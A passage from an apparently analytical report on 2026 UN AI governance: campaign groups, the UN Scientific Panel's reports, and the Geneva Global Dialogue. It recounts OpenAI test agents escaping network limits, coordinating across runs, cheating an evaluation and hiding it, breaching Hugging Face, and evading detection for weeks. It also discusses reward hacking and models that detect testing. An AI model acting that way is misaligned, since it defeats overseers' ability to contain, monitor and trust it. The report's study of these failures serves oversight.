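None of the four campaigns appears to have received a request from a group of small states. Guerreschi wrote his plan and then looked for governments to join it. FLI's recommendations to the New Delhi summit mention that UN Secretary-General Guterres named the institute "civil society co-champion for AI" in 2021 (Bello 2026, in *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*). That shows FLI has some standing at the UN, but Guterres did not appoint it to speak for small states.

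The campaigns also share a small circle of backers. Jaan Tallinn co-founded FLI, which sponsors AI Safety Connect, and has been the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave Guerreschi's coalition its seed money. He was a member of the former presidents' panel and spoke at the AI Safety Connect session in New Delhi, where he called for a slowdown at the leading laboratories. None of this is secret, and few other donors have funded work on the subject. But a diplomat who hears the same warning from three organisations may be hearing it from closely connected people.

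The campaigners' statements show the difference in priorities. Aguirre welcomes the calls for capacity-building at the UN but says "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions", and none of the four measures he lists is about access to AI. For an official from Saint Kitts and Nevis, computing power and training are practical solutions. FLI's treaty work gives the subject more weight, with benefit sharing as one of its seven parts.

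A campaign can give useful advice without being invited. Non-governmental organisations helped small states in the High Seas Treaty talks, and nobody seems to have complained that these organisations lacked a mandate. Problems arise when a campaign presents its own plan as what the excluded countries want. AI Safety Connect mostly avoids this by letting ministers speak for themselves, even when their aims differ from those of its founders.

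Three days after the Finnish-Norwegian call, AI Safety Connect and two partner organisations took a different approach from Guerreschi's and asked more governments to join the coalition that Finland and Norway had started. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) had 22 organisations as signatories by 28 September, including FLI. The organisations wanted coalition members to open negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority that could verify them. They also wanted independent scientists and civil society, presumably including some of the organisations themselves, to take part in the talks.

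## The UN Scientific Panel and the work of safety researchers

The campaign groups that backed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September 2026 wanted independent scientists to take part in future talks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already had 40, and governments without their own experts stood to gain most from their work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's chairs, has warned for years about losing control of AI. Many of the other members think different problems are more pressing.

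### Choosing the members

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. The Secretary-General picked 40 after the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications. His list needed the General Assembly's approval, which it gave on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 states did not vote. The United States called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate" (Euronews, 2026).

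Two of the 40 members are nonetheless American, because members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. By UN regional group, 15 members come from Western countries, ten from Asia-Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The former Assembly presidents' AGI panel had no African members. The small state of Saint Kitts and Nevis also has a member on the UN panel, the computer scientist Alvitta Ottley.

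Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and has spent years fighting disinformation. In interviews before the Global Dialogue, which appear in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Ressa spoke of an "information Armageddon" and Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Few of the Panel's other members are safety researchers. They include a particle physicist, a philosopher, a specialist in children's lives online and several people who work on language technology.

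The Assembly asked the Panel for one summary report a year that is relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. Members serve for three years and can add thematic briefs whenever they think one is necessary. Their first report had to be ready for the Global Dialogue in July 2026, so they wrote it in the three months after their first meeting in March. They met in person once, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

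### The report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The members began with what AI systems can do, although the Assembly had left the word "capabilities" out of their instructions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the best score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months, and it has risen considerably since. The members were more worried about how these capabilities are measured. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

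They also counted 59 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 by Chinese institutions and 13 by the rest of the world. Companies built 91 per cent of them, so private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The members therefore define the AI divide as a gap in influence as well as access. A country that relies on foreign models may get the technology and still have no control over its standards or how well it fits local needs. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

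The strongest passage is about AI agents, software that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The members wrote that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of them, partly because nobody can reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. They wanted rules on liability and incident reporting to take account of who operates an agent.

AGI appears once in the report, in a list of names that people have used for the field over the years. The panel's members did not rank the dangers, and under a note at the front, no member has to endorse every point. A farming ministry and a cybersecurity agency can each find a chapter to agree with. This approach probably made the report easier to finish in three months, but it gives governments little help in deciding what to do first.

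### Bengio's complaint about the Panel

In May 2026, Bengio seems to have expected a weaker report. Glenn's briefing for the Council of Presidents that month included a slide of remarks that he attributed to Bengio. According to the slide, the Panel had no AGI working group, though one group did look at misalignment. The other members were "much more worried about current harms", and about concentration of power, inequality, human rights, the global South and the environment. In these remarks, Bengio agreed that these issues matter but complained that members pushed back against anything hypothetical, so the report would mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that could plausibly follow from it. He said the resistance came from both members with industry ties and ordinary academics.

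The remark seems to come from a private message, and Bengio may have been blunter than he would be in public. His prediction was too gloomy. The July report mentions loss of control several times in its main chapters, and the summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" and a lack of reliable methods for keeping control. Perhaps he won the argument, or the drafts changed in June. But he was right that present harms would take priority, since they take up far more of the text.

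There is a good case for that order. The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and research on present harms describes things that have already happened. Families have gone to court over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. In 11 countries of the global South, people have turned the images of an estimated 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes. The evidence on AGI is mostly forecasts, and the forecasters disagree. The Panel was also new, and the United States already considered it illegitimate, so opening with its most contested subject would have been risky. Concentration of power is relevant to AGI too, because if a few companies in two countries build it, everyone else will mainly want to know who controls those companies.

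Bengio's side of the argument rests on what the members themselves call an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late. Waiting makes sense for harms that people can repair, but much less sense for loss of control, which might be irreversible. The Panel also has a special responsibility here because it is half of the early warning system that the UN's Advisory Body recommended instead of an agency, and it cannot give much warning if it sets hypothetical dangers aside.

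His point about industry is less convincing. Members with company ties might play down loss of control to avoid regulation, but critics of the companies suspect that firms like talk of uncontrollable machines because it makes their products sound powerful. Both motives probably exist, and neither is evidence of how likely loss of control is.

The Panel is supposed to write an annual report for 193 governments and also serve as an early warning system. Its members' priorities seem right for the report, since most of those governments will never train a large model, but they are a poor fit for early warning.

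### Two technical texts

Safety researchers have their own reference works, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work. It is the second edition of the review that governments commissioned after Bletchley. More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

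*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the problems that researchers think most need solving. It came out of a two-day meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and updates the priorities that experts agreed there a year earlier. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

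| | UN Scientific Panel, July 2026 | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What is AI doing to societies, and who can influence it? | What can general-purpose AI do, and how well do safeguards work? | Which safety problems should researchers solve first? |
| Evidence | Published studies, economic and social statistics, court cases, test scores | Published studies, test scores, laboratory experiments | Expert agreement, with recent incidents and experiments behind it |
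| Time horizon | Mostly the present, with an undated sketch of the future | Scenarios up to 2030 | The next few years of research, without dates |
| Who should act | Member states | Policymakers and developers | Researchers, their funders and AI companies |
| A solution | Skills, institutions, shared standards and legal duties | Several imperfect safeguards in combination | A method that still works when people or models try to get round it |

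The texts differ mostly because they are written for different readers. Their authors overlap, so the differences don't come from one group not knowing what the other knows. Bengio chairs the safety report, helps steer the Singapore text and co-chairs the Panel. Leslie Teo of Singapore worked on the Singapore text and is a member of the Panel. The Panel also cites the safety report for its "evidence dilemma".

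Sexual deepfakes of children show the contrast because both the Panel and the Singapore group cover them. The Panel treats them as a violation of children's rights, reports the number of victims and calls for legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. Casper and colleagues regard the science as comparatively mature. They want shared filters that keep abuse images out of training data, and safeguards that still work after someone modifies a model. They see getting companies to adopt these tools as the main obstacle, and engineers need governments to help overcome it.

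The Singapore group also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model just after one of the Panel's annual reports could therefore be available to everyone before the next. Diplomats who wanted to act before then would have to move faster than any UN process on AI has so far.

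The Singapore Consensus gives few instructions to a government without an AI laboratory. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but it acknowledges that research won't be enough. It says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives and more accountability before they will use them.

### The Hugging Face incident

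The Panel's July report listed likely subjects for its first briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Three weeks later OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into another company, and the Panel wrote about that instead. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* came out on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York.

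Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in closed environments. The agents got around the network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI wanted to keep separate, cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No person directed the agents' individual steps.

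The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, so the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test and reached Hugging Face while searching for useful information. The article draws on a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) puts the number of agents at 1,200 and reports that two later generations continued undetected for weeks.

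The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face had already reported a break-in by then. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that OpenAI confirmed its agents were responsible on 21 July, five days after that report.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations press release for the brief, defines it as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI stopped its agents, but weeks late, so it did not stop them reliably. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for a worse situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no easy way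 to regain it. By that standard, the July incident was at most a near miss. Stuart Russell called the incident a "significant loss of control". The Panel was more cautious about the future and gave no probability for a severe case.

The test conditions also limit what the incident can prove. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had deliberately used fewer guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. An agent that books flights works under very different conditions. Still, nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside company or conceal what they were doing.

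### What researchers asked

Safety researchers wanted to know why the tests, the monitoring and the containment all failed.

The testing problem begins with the impossible tasks. If a system is rewarded for a high score that it cannot earn honestly, training may teach it to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage in which the Panel distinguishes this from ordinary error. A system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge improves as it learns more, but a system with the wrong goal gets worse as it becomes more capable, because it pursues that goal better. If this is what happened at OpenAI, making the next model more capable will not fix the problem.

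Monitoring is harder when agents cooperate. Someone who checks each test run separately may see nothing unusual, because the agents' plan is spread across many runs. The Panel had warned in July that evaluations of single agents cannot detect risks that come from groups. Casper and colleagues wanted monitoring of groups of agents for the same reason, though mainly to catch people who misuse them. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so a company may struggle to check whether its own supervision works.

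Containment is the most familiar of the three. Network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and the response to the alarm all failed at once. A good security team knows how to do most of this better, and in its press release the Panel names neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The Panel also describes a "more insidious and grave concern", that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

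One badly secured test shows that OpenAI's security was poor. The evidence that training methods are at fault in general is much weaker, and to reach that conclusion the Panel also has to rely on existing laboratory experiments and other companies' disclosures. Both explanations can be true, but a company that blames its network will hire security engineers, while one that blames its training may have to delay a model.

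The review that produced many of the facts, which OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research to carry out, was limited. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's part was to be brief and to cover specific questions, which is much less than a full investigation of causes. METR had said so openly. The Panel could not go further because it has no power to demand records from a company.

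### What governments asked

Most governments cannot inspect a training method, so they asked what the incident meant for them. Versions of three questions kept coming up: who must be told, who pays for the damage, and who can defend themselves.

No international rule required OpenAI to tell foreign governments anything. The nearest thing to an official international record is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). It is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it adds nothing to what the press reported. In September the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A state with fewer cybersecurity staff than Australia might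 not notice such an intrusion.

Liability depends on where the company is. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and says developers should be legally accountable for cyberattacks by their models, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. He can subpoena the company because its headquarters are in his state. A prosecutor in Uruguay or Senegal would find it much harder to get the same documents.

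The law is also unsettled. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* argues that courts can handle many of the mistakes agents make, and that the hard cases begin when delegation turns into loss of control. The Panel similarly said that in civil liability cases, courts would have to decide what caused the damage and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses might be too large for one firm to cover.

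Some critics thought the Panel made this sound harder than it is. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules. In their view, calling the result misalignment moves the blame from the company to the model. They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of intentions, as when the Panel wrote that agents "willingly" made a sacrifice for the group. Dignum knows the institution from serving on the UN's earlier Advisory Body.

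They are right that a company that runs an experiment should answer for it, whether or not anyone understands why it went wrong. Their complaint about language is also fair, but it has little effect on the Panel's main findings, which rest on what the agents did to real systems. They are less persuasive when they suggest that liability already gives enough reason to act. Liability could make OpenAI pay, and might make it more careful, but OpenAI's engineers would not learn from it how to notice 1,200 cooperating agents next time.

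The Panel had described the problem for defenders before the incident. In spring 2026, new AI models found flaws in widely used software that had survived decades of human review. The Firefox web browser received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Because attackers could also use these models, the developers shared them only with selected organisations. That was prudent, but it also meant that a private company decided who could repair their systems first. The Panel noted that countries in the global South are the most exposed, since they rely on foreign software and have fewer people to respond.

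### How the answers depend on each other

A duty to report an incident usually starts when the company discovers it, and OpenAI took weeks to discover the one involving Hugging Face. A treaty requiring notice within 24 hours would have made no difference to Hugging Face unless OpenAI had been able to see what its agents were doing. Governments that want to be told about incidents therefore have an interest in monitoring research, even if they have no laboratory of their own.

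Researchers need incident reporting just as much. The Panel observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Rival companies learned from the July incident because OpenAI and its victim both published what they knew. OpenAI might not have disclosed a less embarrassing incident with no outside victim. Casper and colleagues list shared reporting of serious cyber incidents among their priorities, but only governments can make it compulsory.

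To decide whether a developer took reasonable care, a judge will probably ask what a competent developer would have done, and the best answers are in technical documents. In a companion report on agents, the Singapore group sets out ten principles, including giving an agent no more access than its task requires, keeping records that outsiders can audit, and making sure that people can interrupt it. If courts or insurers adopted these as a standard, companies would have a financial reason to follow what is otherwise only good advice. A court would also need to know whether the techniques work, and the Singapore group concedes that some, especially those for multiple agents, still need research.

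One of the ten principles, a traceable identity for every agent, also matters to diplomats because an attack could be blamed on the wrong party. Hugging Face did not get confirmation of whose agents had broken in until five days after it reported the attack. A defence ministry in the same position might suspect a hostile state, and its government might respond before the source was confirmed. The Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company policy, and mistaken attribution is one of the more plausible ways this could happen.

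Researchers and governments disagree most about access to models. A researcher who finds that a model is dangerously good at hacking will usually advise the developer to restrict it. For a ministry of health in a poor country, the same model might be the cheapest way to find security holes in its own network. Casper and colleagues call for defensive tools of little use to attackers, which would satisfy both sides, but no dependable ones exist. Until they do, someone has to choose which foreign governments and hospitals get early access, and at present the companies choose, sometimes with the US government.

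## The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first meeting on AI at which all 193 UN member states had a seat. Ministers and diplomats discussed how to govern AI systems. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025 for discussion only. Governments and other groups could compare experience and talk about cooperation, but they had no text to negotiate and nothing to vote on. The only collective outcome would be a summary by the two co-chairs. India's minister of state for external affairs nevertheless called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", according to *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the second afternoon.

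### What the co-chairs could decide

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session. For 2026 they were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. López called both missions "quite small", and Tammsaar thanked three staff members who had worked on the preparations for 249 days.

The co-chairs cannot widen the mandate, but they run the consultations, shape the programme and write the summary. The Assembly's resolution lists seven themes, which the organisers sorted into four clusters, according to the event's website, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A minister and someone from outside government led the discussion of each cluster. The last column of the table lists the four areas of convergence that the co-chairs reported afterwards, each beside the cluster it fits best. These areas are taken from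 the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

| Cluster | Themes from the resolution | State that co-chaired | Convergence in the co-chairs' summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | Gabon | AI can help development if countries build capacity and weigh the risks |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, data and models | Senegal | Investment, partnerships and shared knowledge are essential |
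| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; interoperability of national approaches | Costa Rica | Nobody can govern AI alone, so approaches should be inclusive and interoperable |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Spain | Human rights, and children especially, need protection throughout an AI system's life |

One cluster covered both safe systems and interoperability, meaning that countries' rules fit together well enough for companies and regulators to work across borders. The list of four convergences included interoperability, but the only safety issue on it was the protection of children. Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes, had told the closing session that her cluster discussed shared methods for evaluating AI, incident reporting, and clear responsibility for agents as they become more autonomous. Participants brought incident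 reporting back after the Assembly had left it out of the Dialogue's purpose, but the convergences do not mention it.

The human rights cluster covered human oversight, the theme closest to loss of control. Linda Bonyo, the Kenyan lawyer who co-chaired the cluster, reported that participants discussed children, funding for rights groups, AI workers, artists, democracy and software that manages employees. In discussions like these, human oversight usually means that a person is accountable for a decision about somebody's job or benefits, and seldom that an engineer can stop a model that is copying itself.

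These pairings are reasonable, since seven themes had to fit into two days, and they need not reflect bad faith. But the summary would probably have been different if safety and human oversight had been discussed in the same room.

### Capacity for governments, safety for the others

The consultations lasted six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, gives the date of the co-chairs' letter asking for written views as 18 March 2026 in its submission, *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). That left less than four months before the meeting.

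The OECD's submission (2026) shows that respondents were asked to choose up to four of the resolution's themes that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The ranking therefore seems to count how many respondents in each group chose a theme, not how they ordered the themes. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and many probably did. The ranking also does not show how large the gap was between first and second place.

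Respondents were also choosing what they themselves wanted to work on, not necessarily what they feared most. A communications ministry can train officials and apply for computing time but can do little about an AI laboratory in California. A research institute has no population to connect to the internet, so it loses nothing by not selecting capacity-building.

"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is also a broad label. The European think tank CFG ticked it along with interoperability, human rights, and transparency and oversight, but not capacity-building. CFG described safety as covering the other three themes it ticked, and named transparency, accountability and oversight as its top priority. It wanted to measure the gap between how much autonomy a law allows an AI system and how much the system has in use. Another organisation could have ticked the safety box because of biased hiring software.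 AGI was not on the list, so the ranking does not measure how many respondents cared about it.

Even if all 193 governments responded, they would account for only about one in eight submissions. The other respondents chose to take part, and organisations with staff who write policy papers in English are more likely to do so.

Still, the result fits what governments said in the hall. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Lesotho's deputy prime minister gave the best argument for putting capacity first, saying that a country without skills and institutions cannot regulate AI or help write the rules. Malawi's minister said that poor countries were held to the same high standards without the means to meet them, and so had to choose between accepting unacceptable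 risks and falling behind.

On this argument, capacity comes before safety because safety depends on it, but that is true of only some kinds of capacity. A team that can test a model before a hospital uses it makes the hospital safer, while a new data centre doesn't. Most of the requests in Geneva covered both, with no order of priority. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would also pay for skills, data and computing power together, and a government that spent its share on servers could end up using far more AI with no better way to check it.

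### Who mentioned superintelligence

Governments and groups of governments made 56 statements in their two plenary slots. None used the term AGI or the phrase "loss of control". Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, came closest to mentioning AGI when he listed the stages of the technology as generative AI, agentic AI and "maybe tomorrow" superintelligence. His next sentence was about whether AI would bring people together, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening morning.

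President Mikheil Kavelashvili of Georgia said that preventing existential risks was decisive for a safe digital future, and described AI as an autonomous force that can make its own decisions, but he feared losing control over language and culture. The clearest statement about human control of AI came from Russell Dlamini, prime minister of Eswatini, a kingdom of about 1.2 million people. He said that AI systems must not regulate themselves or "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority", which a safety researcher would recognise as a rule against unsupervised self-improvement.

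Speakers who did not represent governments said more. Guterres told the delegates that their institutions were not ready for "machines that decide" and asked for common baselines for frontier systems. Yoshua Bengio, presenting the Scientific Panel's report, said there were no known technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions or laws. He ended by warning that most people underestimate how far machine intelligence may grow. One of his colleagues listed loss of control as a failure of alignment, along with sycophancy and deception.

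Jaan Tallinn gave the subject its longest treatment on the second afternoon, speaking for the Future of Life Institute on the last panel. He said that the leading companies were openly using their own AI to speed up AI development, and that the autonomy they were giving machines could end in a complete loss of control. He thought competition was forcing the pace, and that international pressure could help companies that wanted to slow down. Asked for one word to carry to the next session, he chose "urgency", saying that AI was changing every quarter and would soon change every month, while the Dialogue would meet once a year.

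Tallinn also said that companies know far more than governments about how capable and how safe their systems are. About an hour earlier, the American representative, Katie Strickland, had similarly said that industry is aware of the state and direction of AI in a way that government is not. But Strickland concluded that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work, while Tallinn concluded that other countries needed a real say.

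The delegates' silence on loss of control doesn't prove they dismissed it. Few had more than three minutes, the mandate pointed them towards cooperation and development, and many had to report on their national strategies. Most had also received the Panel's report only that week. But a government that considered the danger urgent could have spent one minute on it. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems four days after the Dialogue closed.

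Several governments asked for binding rules. Austria's state secretary said that the world needed a binding framework because "good intentions do not stop harm". Luxembourg wanted binding rules wherever voluntary principles fall short, and Eswatini wanted rules that people can audit and enforce. Bahrain announced that it was leading exploratory work with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, for a study of a global AI treaty. The Dialogue had no power to adopt recommendations, so it could only record these requests.

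### A seat and three minutes

The co-chairs' summary reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE. About 30 member states did not send a delegation. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states had registered, and some accounts give that figure as attendance.

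Of those 163 delegations, 52, or just under a third, spoke for their own country in the two government slots. Heads of state and government, their deputies and speakers for groups of countries had five minutes, and anyone else speaking for a single country had three. The microphones switched off automatically when time ran out, cutting off the foreign minister of the Republic of Congo as he spoke of global consensus and Strickland as she invited other countries to join the United States. The co-chairs apologised to those still on the list and asked them to email their statements. A few more countries, including Austria and Russia, spoke that evening, and Chile spoke again.

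Other participants had more time than the ministers. The first morning opened with a ten-minute performance by a composer, AI agents and robots, which is as long as three ministers' statements. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a keynote of about a thousand words, more than twice the length of the statement from the Maldives. Much of it was about the gap between rich and poor countries, and a minister from the global South might have agreed with most of it. But his company will decide what to build in those countries, and it also had more time to speak than their ministers did.

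Delegation size also limited participation. The clusters seem to have met two at a time, two on the first afternoon and two on the second morning, so a delegate who came alone could not have followed both safety and human rights. Two other international events on digital policy filled the rest of the week in Geneva, and small missions had to decide what to skip there too.

Bonyo said that visa refusals had kept out several invited Africans, including a representative of AI workers. She estimated that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get to Geneva, while some other participants had spent only €200. The *Civil Society Read Out Report* from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and rights groups, adds that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a role, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly.

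States without leading AI companies held every government post that shaped the meeting, and the United States and China held none. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and Gabon, Senegal, Costa Rica and Spain helped to lead the clusters. This gave them real influence, but only over the Dialogue itself. The two ambassadors who wrote the summary had more control over the outcome than the other 161 delegations combined, but the summary is not binding, even on governments that agree with it.

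Civil society groups also asked for the summary to include red lines, such as bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four areas of convergence contain none.

Ali Ihusaan, the minister from the Maldives, told the delegates that his country of half a million people was "not here to be a footnote". López repeated the line in her closing speech and said it had stayed with her. That was a good result for a country with three minutes to speak, but it did not change anyone's access to a model or a company's decision to release one.

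### How observers judged it

The UN's own assessment was positive. Tammsaar hoped the Dialogue would start a "San Francisco moment" for AI, after the city where 50 states signed the UN Charter in 1945. Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, argued that universal membership gives the UN a legitimacy no other forum can match. He is right, but unlike the 1945 conference, the Dialogue did not produce a treaty.

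Other UN officials were more sober in public a few days later. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Tech Policy Press, reports that Baerbock, the Assembly's president, was asked how the UN could give the global South more than "a performative seat at the table" and answered that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, said that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

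*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by lawyers on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, looks for common themes in the participants' published statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, but Japan, Türkiye, and the G77 and China did not mention human rights. A Uruguayan diplomat delivered the G77 statement, so a government can care about human rights and still deliver a statement that omits them. The only theme the post finds throughout the meeting is access to the technology and the ability to set conditions on it, where it says the UN could deliver some commitments.

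*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, sees more promise in interoperability. It takes up a Costa Rican suggestion for a minimum version by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, common incident reports and tests in several languages. It acknowledges that none of this can bind the United States or China. It also describes the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a regulator, as a proposal that came out of the meeting, and compares it to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The programme, however, lists the Dialogue of Dialogues as a 90-minute session with keynotes and a panel. The aviation body adopts technical standards that governments apply to aircraft, and the Dialogue of Dialogues does not yet have a comparable role.

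Access and interoperability would help different groups of countries. Common terms and risk categories cost little and suit states that already regulate AI or have companies selling it abroad. They do less for Malawi, which needs electricity first. Access would help Malawi, but it needs funding. Guterres told the meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure had reached almost half a trillion dollars in a year and that public money for capacity in developing countries was "a rounding error" beside it. The fund he proposed depends on voluntary contributions, so the lawyers' optimism about commitments may be premature.

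Neither approach gives a government a say in whether a company releases a dangerous model. Daniel Stauffacher, the founder of the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, made this point at a conference in Shenzhen in August. According to the text of his speech, he welcomed that every state now has a seat and shared evidence, but he found no connection to the places where people evaluate models, decide on releases and write standards (Stauffacher 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

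Stauffacher's foundation has helped launch a proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which lists loss of human control as one of four risks. It includes a "two-key release" for the most dangerous systems, so that a developer could not release one alone. The difficulty is deciding who would hold the second key. If the developer's own government held it, other countries would have about as much say over the release as before.

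His criticism seems the most serious of these, because it applies even if the Dialogue does everything its supporters hope for. But it is a little hard on a first meeting. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue work towards a Global AI Governance Roadmap over several years, and nobody expected one after two days. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, value the meeting as a rare opening while other channels for cooperation are closing.

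### A commission for leaders

Right after the Dialogue, the ITU held its yearly AI for Good summit in the same city and launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has far fewer participants than the Dialogue. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin presented the commission. Stokel-Walker reports that its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but the American and Chinese governments are not members.

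The commission's task is to widen access to AI, build trust in it and narrow digital divides, but it has no power to regulate. The ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010. Over 15 years of that commission's advocacy, broadband spread a great deal, but about a quarter of the world's people are still offline. It is hard to tell how much the Broadband Commission influenced either outcome.

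No civil society groups or academics have a place on the commission. Critics objected in an open letter to Bogdan-Martin that states and companies should not shape AI governance alone. One signatory, the child safety researcher Sonia Livingstone, argued that organisations working with vulnerable people are usually the first to hear when AI harms them. The ITU could answer that the commission is meant to build things, and that the companies on it own the chips and data centres. But those companies also sell them, so a commission that advises poor countries on access would benefit from a member with no commercial interest.

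For a small state, the commission may matter more than the Dialogue. Kagame can speak to the people who run Nvidia and Microsoft as a fellow member, which is more useful to Rwanda than a three-minute statement. Most of the 193 governments do not have that opportunity, and no rule entitles them to it.

### New York, May 2027

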